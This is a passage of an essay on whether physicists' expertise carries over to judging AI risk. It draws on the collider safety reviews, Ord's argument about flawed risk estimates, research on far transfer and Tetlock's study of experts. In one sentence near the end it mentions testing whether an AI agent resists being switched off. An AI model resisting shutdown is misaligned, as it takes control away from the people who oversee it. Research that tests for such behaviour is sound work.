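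Some people asked whether the machine might make a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, recounts how the physicist Wilczek, later one of Hawking's co-authors on AI, tried to reassure them but made things worse. He raised a different possibility, a "strangelet", which is a clump of matter containing a third kind of quark in addition to the two in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei and convert them, growing until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but reporters were soon asking about it.

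The laboratory commissioned a report from Wilczek and three other physicists. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they concluded that the proposed mechanisms were "firmly excluded". One of their main arguments was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years, many at higher energies, without destroying it. A second group of physicists calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

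Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. It is the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Writing *X* for the disaster and *A* for the argument being sound, the true probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose experts estimate the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Their argument looks solid, so the chance that it contains a serious flaw is only one in a thousand, and if it does, the chance of disaster is also only one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times their estimate and makes up nearly all of the total.

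The calculation for RHIC had about 30 steps. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The reasoning did contain a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw didn't change the conclusion, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

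Physicists learned from this. When the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was about to start, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that it was safe. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. There would be danger only if all three arguments failed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano also gave a figure of less than 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk. The three arguments are far more convincing than that figure, because no human argument is reliable enough to justify a number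 so small.

Both colliders ran for years without harm, and the physicists' conclusions were very probably right, but the reviews had weaknesses that more physics wouldn't have fixed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent complains that hardly anyone had seriously examined how unlikely a catastrophe must be before an experiment can go ahead. Taken literally, a risk of two in a billion per year to 6.5 billion people means 13 expected deaths a year. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) looks at incentives and notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, its European rival. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommended that one team argue for safety while another looks for flaws.

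The equation is also useful for AI, but its effect is different because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are, as Price points out, "very far from tiny". A small chance of error hardly changes a calculated risk of 10%. But anyone who puts the risk at one in a million needs an argument about as trustworthy as those for the LHC. Doubt also lowers very high estimates. If the argument behind Tegmark's 90% has an even chance of being sound, and the risk is 10% if it isn't, the overall risk is 50%.

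A physicist's training can help expose overconfident claims that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. It can't supply the missing evidence, because there is no natural record for superintelligent machines like the one for particle accelerators, whose safety is supported by billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

### Subjects that physicists don't study

Mathematical fluency helps physicists read machine learning papers, which use much of the same calculus, probability and linear algebra. It also helps them assess claims of impossibility. A good physicist can follow Gödel's proof fairly easily, but knowing what the theorem implies about minds takes proof theory, the branch of logic that studies what formal systems can prove. Few physicists learn it, and Feferman's list of errors in *Shadows of the Mind* shows that even a mathematical physicist as outstanding as Roger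 Penrose can go wrong there.

Physics courses don't teach how companies train and test AI systems either. Without that knowledge, a physicist can easily take one wrong answer as evidence of what a model can never do, or a high score as evidence of general ability when the score is partly due to software around the model. A physicist can learn these things fairly quickly, as Kaplan did, but has to learn them from people who build the systems.

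Evidence on institutions and incentives is harder for a physicist to learn. Whether companies will slow down or governments will keep a treaty depends on what they stand to gain and whether anyone can catch them cheating. The evidence on this is mostly historical. Tegmark's argument for prohibition needs this evidence more than it needs anything from his own research.

The remaining gap in physicists' skills is philosophy of mind. Tegmark and Penrose know much the same physics, yet Tegmark thinks the brain is a computer and Penrose thinks it isn't. The physics they share doesn't settle the question, though Penrose hopes new physics will.

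### Does thinking like a physicist transfer?

In more than a century of research, psychologists have found little evidence that practice in one field improves performance in another that is only loosely related. They call this effect far transfer, and people often assume it when they credit physicists with a general ability to solve problems in any field.

In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined the results of many experiments in which children learned chess or music, or trained their working memory, and then took tests of other abilities. Children who learned music improved by 0.25 standard deviations more than children who did nothing special, but by only 0.03 more than children who did some other activity, which suggests that most of the benefit came from novelty or high expectations. For working-memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05, although it improved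 performance on other memory tasks by more than 0.4.

Bigand and Tillmann (2022), in *Near and far transfer*, dispute the result for music. They reanalysed data from a later paper by Sala and Gobet and found that it had left out some favourable results for music but not the corresponding ones for the control groups. When they restored the missing results, the effect was 0.23 standard deviations, small but statistically significant.

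These were mostly short courses for children, so they are weak evidence about people who spend ten years becoming physicists, and nobody will run an experiment that randomly assigns people to physics doctorates. But Sala and Gobet also describe an old explanation of transfer, in which a skill carries over to the extent that the two tasks share elements. This fits the physicists' record quite well. Fitting a power law to a neural network's errors is almost the same task as fitting one to particles, while predicting whether China would sign a treaty has hardly anything in common with either.

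They also found that chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive tests, and think this is because clever people take up chess. Physics could also attract people who are already clever, in which case a physicist who reasons well about AI might have reasoned just as well after a degree in law.

### The trouble with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasts. According to David Epstein's article *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he collected 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years from 284 experts on politics and economics, who had more than 12 years of experience on average. They did badly, and neither experience nor working in the relevant speciality helped much. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened anyway, and more than a quarter of the events they called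 certain didn't happen.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, takes Tetlock's book to show that experts were bad at forecasting, other people were worse, and simple statistical rules beat both. People often conclude instead that experts are useless. Specialists had no great advantage over experts from other fields, which should encourage a well-read physicist a little, but not someone who hasn't done the reading.

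How experts thought mattered more to the accuracy of their forecasts than what they had studied. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many. The foxes, who combined several ideas and changed their minds more readily, forecast better than the hedgehogs, who explained everything with a single idea. The hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-term questions in their own specialities, where they knew enough to fit almost any event into their theory.

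Physicists risk relying too heavily on a single idea when they judge AI, because their field has had enormous success with single ideas that cover everything. Penrose has used Gödel's theorem to argue against AI in print since 1989, though the way AI works has changed completely several times since then. Kaku used the size of an atom as the basis for his forecast for a whole industry.

However, people who relied mainly on one idea, that larger models would keep improving, predicted the last few years of AI rather well. The superforecasters Tetlock identified in later research underestimated how fast AI would improve. Tetlock's findings are also about politics and economics, so they apply more directly to predictions about treaties and company behaviour than to predictions about what the next model can do.

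### A question without an owner

Some people would object to judging physicists this way, arguing that no field has expertise in all of AI risk. Machine learning researchers don't study treaties, political scientists don't train models, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence. Everyone who addresses the question is therefore partly an outsider, so it seems unfair to single out physicists.

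Ord and colleagues thought a full assessment of the LHC's risks would need an interdisciplinary group, even though physicists had the strongest claim to be the experts on colliders. The assessment depended on physics, but also on how often arguments fail and how much future generations matter.

But even if everyone is an outsider, some people may know more than others. Most parts of the question also fall within an existing field. Machine learning researchers can test whether an AI agent resists being switched off, and political scientists can study which treaties states have kept. Nobody is responsible for putting the parts together, though.

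Carlsmith's study of the brain shows how to do that job well. He is a philosopher, and says he is not an expert in neuroscience, computer science or physics. He consulted more than 30 experts in those fields, published notes of what they told him, and warned that they might have leaned towards lower estimates. He asked Kaplan and other physicists about Landauer's limit, and neuroscientists about neurons.
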